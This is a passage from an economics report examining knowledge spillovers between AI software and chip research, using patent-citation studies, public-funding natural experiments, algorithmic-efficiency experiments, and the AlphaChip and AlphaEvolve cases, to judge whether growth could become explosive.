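Both versions are also symmetrical, so the closeness between the software company and the chip company is the same in either direction. The companies' pools can still differ, because one may do more research than the other, but the closeness measure doesn't show which way knowledge flows. Since a loop is strongest when spillovers are equal in both directions, assuming symmetry can make a weak loop look strong.

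The measure also responds slowly to change. In the updated study, a company's position in technology depends on all its patents from 1970 to 2006, although the financial data continue to 2015. A chip company that turned to AI in 2012 would keep the position that its older patents gave it. A company that first applied for a patent after 2006 isn't in the sample, which rules out the newer AI laboratories.

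### Natural experiments with public funding

Public research budgets provide another way to avoid common shocks, because governments sometimes move money for reasons unrelated to how promising a technology is.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. The department announces topics on which it wants research, and companies apply. It may choose topics that are already advancing quickly, so simply counting later patents on those topics would be misleading. But some states add their own money when a local company wins a federal grant, so a topic's funding depends partly on where the winning companies happen to be. An earlier version of the study linked funding to inventions by matching the wording of the department's announcements to classes of patents, according to a National Academies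 appendix.

For every patent that grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. This is the most direct evidence of spillovers between fields from any natural experiment. The method doesn't depend on inventors citing each other's work, so it can detect knowledge that spreads without leaving a record.

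The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, uses peer review to choose which applications to fund. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used rigidities in the review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They linked grants to later company patents through publication data. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 patents. NBER's summary of the same working paper, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives 3.1 patents in the research area that received the money.

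Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from studies of single programmes like these may not represent public research in general. Looking at the whole economy avoids that problem but leaves far fewer independent changes in funding to learn from.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, took the second approach. They used historical records to classify every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major federal agencies, so they could exclude changes made in response to the economy. They found that more funding for nondefense research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. The December 2025 version estimates returns of 140 to 210%, compared with 150 to 300% in an earlier version.

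Defense research had no significant effect on productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute this to the time defense innovations often take to reach the public, according to a summary of the 2023 draft by the think tank ITIF (2024). If they are right, how far knowledge spreads depends partly on secrecy, and estimates from published science would be too high for companies that keep their discoveries secret. But defense research may also have less effect because much of it goes into weapons with no civilian use.

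Dyèvre (2024) found that spillovers from public research had at least twice as large an effect on company productivity as spillovers from private research. The study used two sources of independent variation. The first was sudden changes in federal funding, such as those that followed wars and the space race, which affected some companies more than others because of the technologies they used. The second was chance in the assignment of patent examiners. Lenient examiners approve some applications that strict ones would reject, which affects how visible an invention becomes to other inventors.

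Dyèvre then used a growth model to estimate that the decline in public research explains a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth. That figure depends on the model as well as on the experiments, and the estimates behind it have changed. Dyèvre estimated in a January 2024 draft that a 1% fall in public research spillovers lowers a company's productivity growth by 0.17%, but revised the effect to between 0.03% and 0.08% in a June 2024 draft.

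### Why a social return is not φ

Suppose a software company adds $100 to its research stock and the returns that Lucking and colleagues estimated apply. The company earns $14 a year and others gain $44. Who gets the $44 changes the effect on the explosion condition but not the social return.

| Who gains the $44 | How they gain | Effect in the growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Other software companies | Their own research finds more | Already part of r for software |
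| Chip designers | Their own research finds more | φ from software to chips |
| Delivery companies | They plan better routes for the same trucks | Higher output, which can pay for more computers |

In the first row, φ is zero because economists already count this spillover between companies when they estimate the returns to software research by comparing the whole field's progress with the whole field's effort. Adding it to the explosion condition would count it twice. In the last row, φ is also zero, because delivery companies don't do research in this example. Only the chip designers' gain would lower the threshold through φ, and the published social returns don't separate it from other gains.

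The gap between social and private returns implies that companies do too little research. But the condition for an explosion doesn't depend on how much research they do, so a subsidy could make an explosion happen sooner without changing the level of automation it requires.

Converting these results into φ would also require changing the units. Myers and Lanahan count three patents by others for each patent by a grant recipient, whereas φ is a percentage response to a percentage change. If recipients normally produced 100 patents a year and the others 10,000, one extra patent from recipients would be a 1% increase, and three extra from the others would be a 0.03% increase. If the others normally produced only 1,000, the same three patents would be a 0.3% increase, which is ten times as large.

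Dollar returns have the same problem. At a return of 150%, a 1% increase in research capital raises output by 0.075% if that capital is worth 5% of yearly output, but by 0.75% if it is worth 50%.

Suppose, however, that a study did find the right percentage: that 1% more research effort in one field eventually raises the level of technology in another by e%, with no change in the second field's own research effort. The extra effort first improves the technology of the source field by its own returns to research, r. Each 1% of that improvement then raises the receiving field's technology by φ/β in the long run. So e = r · φ/β, where r belongs to the source and β to the receiver, which gives

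φ = e · β / r

(This leaves out any gains that pass back to the source, which are small if φ is small.)

Suppose e = 0.1, with β = 1 and r = 1 for software and β = 0.2 and r = 5 for chips, in line with the estimates in the previous section. Then φ is 0.1 × 0.2/1 = 0.02 from software to chips and 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02 from chips to software. Economy-wide averages of β = 1 and r = 1 would instead give φ = 0.1 in both directions, which is five times too high. The accuracy of φ therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates of β and r.

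### What a conversion would have to assume

The formula holds only if the receiving field's research effort stays the same, which often isn't true. In *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues studied a multi-billion-euro programme that funded clusters of academic research in France. They measured how close each company's work was to the funded science. The quarter of companies with the most exposure increased their research effort by 20% relative to the quarter with the least. In the paper's 2025 version, each euro of academic research spending led companies to spend another €0.81 on their own research. Lucking and colleagues also find some evidence that companies do more research when others do. Attributing all the resulting inventions to φ would overstate φ, because some come from this extra effort, which belongs to R in the equation for producing ideas.

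Timing also matters, because the formula uses the long-run response. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates that an expansion of nondefense research would raise productivity by 0.2% to 0.4%, but only after seven years or more. A study that ended after three years would miss some of the effect. Patents appear sooner, but using them to measure φ requires assuming that each patent represents the same amount of progress, whether it is for a drug or a chip.

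Averages across industries can also hide large differences. *Heterogeneous Effects of Public R&D Spillovers and Structural Change*, a working paper that uses company data from 1950 to 2020, finds that a 1% increase in public research spillovers raises value added per worker by 1.51% in manufacturing companies and by 0.33% in service companies. It also finds that larger companies benefit more, whereas Dyèvre finds that the decline in public research has hurt smaller companies more. Given such disagreements about who benefits, one can't assume that software and chips are close to the average.

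The equation on Dyèvre's poster is the closest to the form needed for the growth models. It relates a company's productivity growth to its own research effort and to the growth of private and public patents, with the patents weighted by the company's exposure to each technology. Its coefficients multiply patent growth, much as φ/β multiplies the growth rate of the other technology in the steady-growth equation for software and hardware. But Dyèvre estimates one coefficient for all public patents and another for all private ones. Estimating φ between software and chips would require a separate coefficient for each pair of fields, and company productivity would have to be a good measure of progress in a field.

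It would also need an equation for the opposite direction. The NIH study follows knowledge from public research to companies, and the energy study follows it from grant recipients to other inventors. Neither measures how much the resulting inventions later help the original researchers. A one-way estimate of φ is useful for correcting the returns to research, but it can't show how much two fields amplify each other.

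None of these studies isolates spillovers between software and semiconductors. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) compare their results with the research provisions of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes the American semiconductor industry. They calculate that at its peak, the expansion in nondefense research would raise output by over $40 billion in one year, more than the provisions cost over a decade. But this estimate uses the effects of nondefense research as a whole, so it doesn't show that chip research has unusually large spillovers or that any of the benefit goes to software.

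The company studies include both chip and software firms, and Lucking and colleagues examine how the results vary by industry. But even a separate estimate for the semiconductor industry would combine what chip designers learn from each other with what they learn from software, materials science and other fields. Isolating the contribution of software would require a change in software research that did not also affect those other fields. Estimating φ in the other direction, from chips to software, would require a second experiment that started with a change in chip research.

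## Estimates of spillovers from patent citations

Patent citations have a direction, unlike measures of closeness between companies. When a chip patent cites a software patent, knowledge may have passed from software to chips. Patent offices also sort patents by technology, so economists can count the citations in each direction between every pair of fields.

### From citations to a map

Take a hypothetical patent office with three fields. Each row counts the citations that one field's new patents make.

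| Citing field | To software | To chips | To games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 600 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Chips | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Games | 250 | 150 | 100 | 500 |

Dividing each row by its total gives citation shares. Of the citations in software patents, 60% go to earlier software patents and 40% to chip patents. Of those in chip patents, 20% go to software patents and 80% to earlier chip patents. Economists call the cited field "upstream" because knowledge flows from it to the field that cites it. Software and chips are upstream of each other, so they form a loop. Games cite both, but no other field cites games, so they are not part of a loop.

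Dividing by the total keeps a field from looking more dependent on others just because it has more patents or makes more citations per patent. It also removes any information about how strongly the field depends on them.

### What a citation records

American applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier inventions they know of, and examiners add others. *Patent citation network analysis* cites Trajtenberg for the view that citations represent causal relationships between inventions. A single citation is not enough to establish such a relationship, because an examiner may have added a patent that the inventor never read. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) notes that patent laws and examination procedures influence citation flows, and instead uses text mining on the abstracts of 6.5 million American patents. Similar wording can also mislead, because two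 fields can share a vocabulary without learning from each other.

Citations also miss knowledge that researchers use as a tool. A chip engineer may use design software, but the finished chip doesn't contain that software, so the chip's patent usually doesn't need to cite patents on it. The same applies to a drug that an AI system helped discover. Citations can therefore provide some evidence of direct knowledge spillovers, but they largely miss AI-mediated ones.

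### Predicting patents from upstream fields

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested whether a field produces more patents when the fields it cites produced many over the previous decade. They used 1.8 million American patents, sorted into 36 broad fields and 484 narrow classes.

The prediction uses the rate at which patents in one field cite those in another, calculated separately for each of the first ten years after the cited invention. For example, if seven-year-old chip patents typically receive 0.02 software citations each, 1,000 chip patents applied for in 1990 add 20 to the expected number of software patents in 1997. Adding up these contributions across all upstream fields and patent ages gives a field's expected patenting. The citation rates come from 1975 to 1994 and the test covers 1995 to 2004, so later citations can't influence the prediction. Using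 old rates is reasonable because the pattern changes slowly, with a correlation above 0.9 between citation shares a decade apart.

| Comparison, using only other fields' patents | Rise in patenting when expected patenting is 10% higher |
|---|---|
| Broad fields, no controls | 8% |
| Broad fields, controlling for field and year | 8.5% |
| Narrow classes, controlling for field and year | 3–4% |
| Narrow classes, ten-year totals, controlling for earlier patenting | 3.5% |

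Coatings, for example, had a similar patenting rate to nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–1984. Coatings drew about a quarter of its outside citations from miscellaneous chemicals, and nuclear technology drew about a quarter from electrical measurement. Patenting in miscellaneous chemicals then grew much faster than in electrical measurement, and after 1995 patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear technology.

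Most of the spillovers into a field come from a few upstream fields, so fields don't all draw equally on one common pool of knowledge. For narrow patent classes, past patents in the ten most important upstream classes predict later patenting, while patents in lower-ranked classes add little or no predictive power.

The 0.85 for broad fields isn't a reliable estimate of the sum of φ from all other fields, for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and colleagues don't hold research effort constant, so the 0.85 includes patents that come from hiring more researchers. Second, the estimate falls by more than half as the fields get narrower. It should rise, because splitting a field turns some of its own knowledge into spillovers between the parts. Noisier data for small classes could explain the fall, as could booms that affect several related fields at once.

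Booms are a particular concern because the results depend on including at least some computer and communication fields, and demand for all kinds of digital technology rose in the 1990s. A boom shared by connected fields should show up in both directions, so Acemoglu and colleagues compared the effects of upstream and downstream fields as a check. They found that upstream fields mattered more.

### Tax changes and the division of research money

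Liu and Ma repeated this test with a control for each sector's research spending. Much as the company studies did, they also used differences in research taxes between American states to find changes in upstream patenting that were not caused by demand. The table shows how past patents predict new ones in 95 American sectors.

| Past patents in | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors that the sector cites | 0.555 | 0.174 |
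| The same sectors, using only variation from research taxes | 0.583 | 0.269 |
| Sectors that cite the sector | −0.112 | 0.152 |
| Industries that supply its inputs | 0.258 | 0.165 |

The estimate from tax changes is the best evidence in the citation literature that the links carry knowledge, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 1.11. The coefficients aren't values of φ, because they apply to an index that sums the logarithms of patent counts over ten years.

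Two fields can influence each other if each cites the other's patents. In the three-field example, software and chip patents cite each other, so each field is both upstream and downstream of the other. This is consistent with the near-zero effect of sectors that cite the sector, because the test shows that knowledge flows from cited sectors to the sectors that cite them.

Liu and Ma's main question is how a country should divide a fixed amount of research among fields. Let Ω be the table of citation shares. The best division is then

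(1−d) · (value of each field to consumers) · (I + d·Ω + d²·Ω² + …)

The sum in brackets is a Leontief inverse in which the factor d discounts later rounds of spillovers. Liu and Ma assume a discount rate of 5% a year and a spillover half-life of about four years, which makes d equal to 0.77.

Suppose consumers in the example value games at 60%, software at 30% and chips at 10%. The best division of research is then 16% for games, 38% for software and 46% for chips. Chips get the most because software and games both build on them. A planner who cared only about long-run growth would put two thirds of research into chips, one third into software and nothing into games. That planner's shares are the fields' "innovation centrality", the eigenvector of Ω with the largest eigenvalue.

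Liu and Ma calculate centrality for 131 patent classes, using more than 36 million patents worldwide. Medical science is the most central, followed by computing, basic electric elements (which include semiconductors) and electric communication. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* reports that an earlier study by Cai and Li also used citation networks to predict how much each sector contributes to knowledge as a whole. Such rankings are useful for dividing a research budget, but they don't measure how strong spillovers are.

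In their 2024 draft, Liu and Ma estimate that dividing research in the best way, without increasing the total, would benefit Americans as much as having 8% higher consumption in every year. They find that too little research goes to semiconductors. The size of the gain is uncertain, since in the abstract of their 2021 working paper they put the benefit of merely matching Japan's efficiency at more than 19.6%.

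### One map, three outcomes

Liu and Ma fix the total strength of spillovers by assuming constant returns to knowledge, which keeps growth "nonexplosive". Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar assumption in the equation they use to motivate their test.

To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the flow of ideas in a field rises by b% when knowledge in every field, including its own, rises by 1%. If each source's share of this effect equals its share of citations, then in the three-field example φ from chips to software is 0.4·b and β for software is 1 − 0.6·b. For chips, φ from software is 0.2·b and β is 1 − 0.8·b.

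| b in both fields | βS·βH | φS·φH | Growth with constant research staffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.129 | 0.065 | Fades |
| 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | Steady |
| 1.1 | 0.041 | 0.097 | Explodes |

All three rows use the same citations and differ only in the total, b, which may also vary between fields. If b is 0.7 in software and 1.2 in chips, growth explodes. If the values are swapped, growth fades, although the average is 0.95 in both cases. A high total matters more in chips because chip patents mostly cite earlier chip patents, so more of the gain stays where returns are high.

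In *Cross-industry productivity growth differences*, Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego (2007) concluded that such differences explain why productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. Using patent data for 14 American industries, they found that the main factor was "receptivity", which is close to b and measures how much research benefits from prior knowledge, whatever its source.

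In their later version, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2009) reached a different conclusion. They found that if knowledge spillovers differed enough between industries to explain productivity growth, the model would wrongly predict how much research each industry does. They concluded that the dominant factor is diminishing returns to research activity, which is closer to λ. Spillovers could still be strong if they were about equally strong in every industry. In that case they wouldn't explain the differences between industries, but they could determine whether growth explodes.

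### An estimate of the total

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, estimated b instead of fixing it. They used 9.83 million American patents granted between 1836 and 2017, divided among about 650 technologies, and more than 90 million citations. Their equation extends the standard one to include knowledge from every field, weighted by citation shares, and uses the same b for every field.

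They found that b is 0.85 when they compare growth in patenting from year to year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. They would expect "exploding dynamics" if b were above 1. The standard errors are below 0.01, so chance variation in the sample can't account for the gap between these estimates and 1.

The network also improved their forecasts. Using data up to 2002, they predicted patenting in each technology from 2003 to 2017 and compared the errors with those of a standard forecast that ignores other fields. The average error was about 20 percentage points smaller with the network, and 28 points smaller when they also supplied the actual later growth of the neighbouring fields. Without that growth data, the network forecast was better on average in 63% of technologies and worse in the rest.

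The main equation can forecast well even if its estimate of b is wrong, and 0.94 may be too high because the equation doesn't control for years in which patenting rises in every field. Suppose that no field learns from any other, but a change in patent law makes patenting grow by 2% in every field one year and by 6% the next. Each field's growth then equals the average growth of the fields it cites, so the equation fits perfectly with b = 1. Shared changes in growth therefore push the estimate towards 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

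Pichler and colleagues compared the real network with 1,000 versions with randomly rewired links. Growth in connected fields was correlated in the real network but not in the random ones. A change that affected every field equally couldn't produce that difference, though a boom in a group of related fields could. Their equation also describes steady growth, which the economy would settle into only if b is below 1, so the method would not fit an economy already above that threshold.

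Even a correct value of 0.94 wouldn't mean that a little automation would set off an explosion. Suppose that software and chips draw only on themselves and each other, both with total b, and that AI does a share f of the research in both. Each 1% improvement in either technology adds 1% to AI labour, which raises the flow of ideas in both fields by f·λ. The total becomes b + 2·f·λ, and growth explodes if

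f > (1−b) / (2λ)

With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 15% of tasks if b is 0.85 and only 6% if b is 0.94. But the estimates with a higher b also imply a lower λ. In Pichler and colleagues' results, the part of growth that comes from a field's own research effort averages 1% over one year and 4% over ten. If research effort grew by 4.3% a year, the rate that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole American economy, λ is about 0.23 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The threshold is then about 32% in both. (This is a rough, original calculation that leaves out investment. Because the published 1% is rounded, λ in the first case could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.35.)

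The agreement arises because a higher b with a lower λ can produce the same past growth from the same research effort. The two estimates mostly differ in how they divide that growth between b and λ, so we can conclude little from how close b is to 1 without also knowing λ.

### Computing, software and AI

Citation data support the idea that computing is part of a loop. In Liu and Ma's map, computing, semiconductors and communications are among the most central fields, which receive a large share of all citations but rarely cite fields outside the centre. Citations between fields are not symmetrical, though. Among the broad fields of Acemoglu and colleagues, patents on computer peripherals draw more on communications than the reverse, while communications draws more on electrical and electronic fields.

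In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of patent classes that reinforce each other through loops. At the start of their data, classes in or fed by such loops had on average twice as many patent applications a year as the rest, and by 2011 they had ten times as many. One would expect this if loops speed up invention, but a class with many patents also has more chances to form links with others, so some of the difference may arise because larger classes are more likely to join loops.

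None of these maps cleanly separates software from hardware. The international patent class for computing, G06, includes processor design, programming methods and neural networks, so a processor patent's citation of a programming patent counts as a spillover within computing. The broad fields used by Acemoglu and colleagues also combine computer hardware and software. The link from G06 to semiconductors is therefore a poor substitute for the link between AI software and AI chips.

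The patent data also cover little or none of the period in which large language models became important. Liu and Ma leave out patents filed after 2014 because many later applications were still under review, and Pichler and colleagues' data end in 2017.

More recent patents would not solve the problem, because much software and AI research never leads to a patent. Researchers publish algorithms as papers or free code, and companies keep many training methods secret. Suppose that chip inventors in the three-field example also drew on 400 pieces of unpatented software knowledge. Including these would raise software's share of the chip row from 20% to 33% (800 out of 2,400). Because each row has to add up to 100%, leaving out unpatented software also makes the other sources' shares too large.

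### What would test the threshold

For two fields, testing the threshold for human research requires four numbers, β for each field and φ in each direction. Accounting for automation also requires λ for each field. With 131 classes, estimating every link separately would require 17,161 coefficients, far too many for about a century of data. It would be more practical to use citation shares as a guide to the pattern of spillovers and estimate a separate total for each field, controlling for research effort and year effects.

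Liu and Ma's tax data could help separate the two directions, but software and chip research often take place in the same states, so a tax credit there affects both. A subsidy that covers chip research but not software would be more informative.

Finally, the study would need a better measure of progress than the number of patents, which can rise because of a change in the law. It could use computation per dollar for chips, and the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance for AI software. These measures would also capture unpatented progress.

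## Observed feedback between AI software, chips and investment

Patent data are of little use for studying the most recent years of AI. Evidence on the current feedback loop comes instead from experiments on algorithms, company reports on AI in chip design, company finances and surveys of executives. Nearly every source covers only one link in the loop, and much of the evidence is companies' descriptions of their own products.

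### How much progress comes from computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with the computing power used in five fields, drawing on decades of records.

| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times more computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
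| Go programs | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | Temperature error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend |

In every field, steady improvement took exponentially growing computing power. How discouraging that is depends partly on the unit used to measure improvement. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points roughly quadruples a program's odds against a fixed opponent. Measured in odds, chess follows an ordinary power law, in which 1% more computing power raises the odds by about 0.6%.

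The last column overstates what computing did by itself. Algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, so when a regression includes only computing, its estimated effect also includes gains from better algorithms. In chess, that leaves just 12% for everything else. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on a single 1994 desktop computer would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat him. Weather forecasters gained satellites as well as faster computers.

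Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering tests, not on the regressions. For example, American government forecasters can run a calculation for two hours instead of the one hour a real forecast allows, to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. Such tests show that computing improves forecasts, but not that it accounts for 94% of the improvement. The size of the chess effect has some outside support, since Deep Blue's designers expected to gain 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. The protein and oil results are much weaker, because a search of about 200 papers found only five protein models with usable computing figures, and only one of four oil companies, BP, had good enough data.

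Even so, the BP result illustrates how computing can offset diminishing returns. With a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that BP had to slightly more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate constant.

None of this measures φ from chips to software. Thompson and colleagues considered using an equation for producing ideas but chose one for output, because an equation for ideas requires a measure of performance per unit of input, and they measured only performance. Their results support the assumption that better chips supply more useful AI work, but don't address whether chips also make programmers more inventive.

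### Algorithms that only pay off on large computers

Some of what researchers count as software progress may come from chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

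The researchers started with a small transformer, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates added for improvements they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold at small scale.

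Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. At an easy performance target, the transformer needed about 1/8 as much computing as the LSTM. At a harder target, which took larger models, it needed about 1/29 as much. They extended the two curves to 2023 computing budgets and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
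| Better division of computing between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. With a very small computing budget, algorithms might have improved efficiency only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

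The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest model in the experiments, which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and the result is sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. Less research has gone into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between them. The total is also a factor of 6.5 below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Training data could explain some of the shortfall, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test that.

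Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The performance target stayed fixed, so growth in model size can't explain the gain. They attribute it to better algorithms, although faster chips would also have cut training time if the comparison used newer machines. If most of the gain does come from algorithms, a lot of progress has not required ever larger computers.

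The size of the link from chips to software also depends on the baseline used to measure efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though the design stays the same, but remains at twofold relative to an ordinary transformer. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so dividing the logarithms (an original calculation) shows measured efficiency rising by roughly 0.35% for each 1% more computing with the LSTM baseline, and by zero with the transformer baseline. The transformer baseline is the relevant one for predicting what happens next, because AI companies already use transformers. More chips would raise efficiency again only if somebody found another algorithm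 that improves with scale.

More chips might also help researchers find better algorithms. An algorithm that works well only on large systems looks mediocre in a small experiment, so researchers with little computing power may discard it. This help from chips would be a direct knowledge spillover from hardware to software. Gundlach and colleagues raise it as an implication of their results but don't estimate its size.

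### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

The best-known case of AI helping to design AI chips began in June 2021, when Google researchers published a method in *Nature* for arranging the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. A bad arrangement makes signals travel further, which slows the chip and increases its power use. The system, later named AlphaChip, treats the task as a game and learns from many attempts, in each of which it places one block at a time on an empty grid and gets a score for the complete layout.

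AlphaChip takes hours to produce chip layouts that would take people weeks or months, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google used it in three successive generations of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for a larger part of the layout each time. The chip designer MediaTek also adapted it.

Other specialists doubted that the method was better than existing ones. In a 2022 study, researchers at Google claimed that a proper implementation of simulated annealing, a decades-old technique, gave better layouts. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and sometimes keeps a harmful one so that it doesn't get stuck. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues reported a similar conclusion at a conference in 2023.

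In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended AlphaChip, which they had helped create, arguing that the 2023 test had not run their method as described. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their work with these objections in mind and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which first appeared in 2023 and has since been revised.

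| Objection | Change in the new test |
|---|---|
| No practice on other chips beforehand | Used the version that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks, and also trained their own |
| Too little computing | Ran 256 parallel jobs to collect experience instead of 26 (Google had run 512) |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the length of training |
| Outdated chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one that Google had published |

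Human experts and simulated annealing still produced better layouts, and annealing used far less computing. Prior practice did let AlphaChip finish a large design on which it otherwise failed. Cheng and colleagues also found that the score AlphaChip optimizes is a poor predictor of the final chip's quality. Among its better layouts, the score's rank correlation with final wiring length was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its rank correlations with two measures of timing were below 0.1.

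As of November 2025, they knew of no published independent reproduction of the 2021 claims, and Google had not fully released the data and code. Google could still be right that AlphaChip works well on Google's own TPU blocks, which outsiders can't test. But AlphaChip's contribution to the feedback loop depends on how it compares with the best alternative. If annealing finds an equally good layout in the same few hours, AI adds nothing to chip progress at this step, however many weeks of human work it replaces.

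### Language models as chip designers

Newer systems write code instead of placing blocks on a chip. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models use the best ones as starting points for new programs. The method works only where a computer can check the result, but much of the work in chip design and AI engineering can be checked this way.

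Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains at several points in the loop.

- In a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. The change passed checks that the circuit still worked, and Google put it into an upcoming chip.
- A better way of assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide.
- A calculation used in training Gemini became 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

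In the third of these, AI software improved AI software directly. It also shows how a large speedup in one part of a process can produce only a small overall gain. Since speeding up the calculation by 23% saved only 1% of training time, the calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time, and making it instantaneous would have saved only around 5%. The 0.7% saving equals about two days' growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

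A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The next generation of TPUs includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed, which the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls counterintuitive yet efficient. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company doesn't say how much faster or cheaper the new TPUs are as a result, or how much sooner they will be ready. The claim that engineers use the tool is credible, since Google has little reason to put a useless circuit into an expensive chip, but only Google can measure the tool's effect.

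Verkor, a chip design company, has gone furthest towards automating the whole design process. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that an AI agent turned a 219-word description into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help. By their estimate, the processor performs about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Others in the industry pointed out that the agent's language models may have seen similar open designs during training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges this, and also that the first version was weak at planning designs, understood timing poorly and needed very precise instructions. The second version took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models, a less familiar task that is much more relevant to the feedback between AI software and chips.

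Both results come from the developers and end with a layout file, not a manufactured chip. Krishna and colleagues promised to publish the processor's source code, which would let others check the design. A successful check would confirm that an agent can carry out every step for a simple chip, but not that agents can do what the best human teams do.

### A faster step is not a faster field

Suppose a new chip takes 24 months from first sketch to mass production, including two months to arrange the blocks. If AI reduces those two months to a day, each generation arrives after 22 months, about 8% sooner. But a tenfold improvement in the AI would then save less than another day. For the feedback loop to last, better AI must keep making chip research more productive, which requires it to take over more of the steps or find better designs.

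None of these reports estimates the share of chip research that AI performs (f for hardware in the explosion condition), and no public figure seems to exist. The closest is Google DeepMind's count of the blocks that AlphaChip arranged in each TPU generation. The count rises, but it covers only one step of chip design at one company. It also doesn't distinguish blocks that needed AI from blocks that an engineer could have placed with annealing.

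The estimated returns for chips also come mostly from a different activity than the one these AI systems automate. Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 5 by counting transistors, and transistor counts grew mostly because each transistor got smaller, mainly through advances in materials science, optics and factory engineering. AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve's work on circuits and Design Conductor all deal with how to use the transistors that manufacturers can make. Multiplying the automated share of chip design by 5 would therefore apply the returns from shrinking transistors to the automation of design.

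AI has contributed somewhat to chip manufacturing. Substrate, a company developing chip-making technology, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Google DeepMind describes the speedup only as "multi-fold". With faster simulations, engineers can try more ideas on a computer, but they still have to build the machine and test it on real silicon.

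The delays also differ. Google could install AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its data centres as soon as it had tested the rule, but it could not use the circuit until the next TPU.

### From AI to other research and to firms' output

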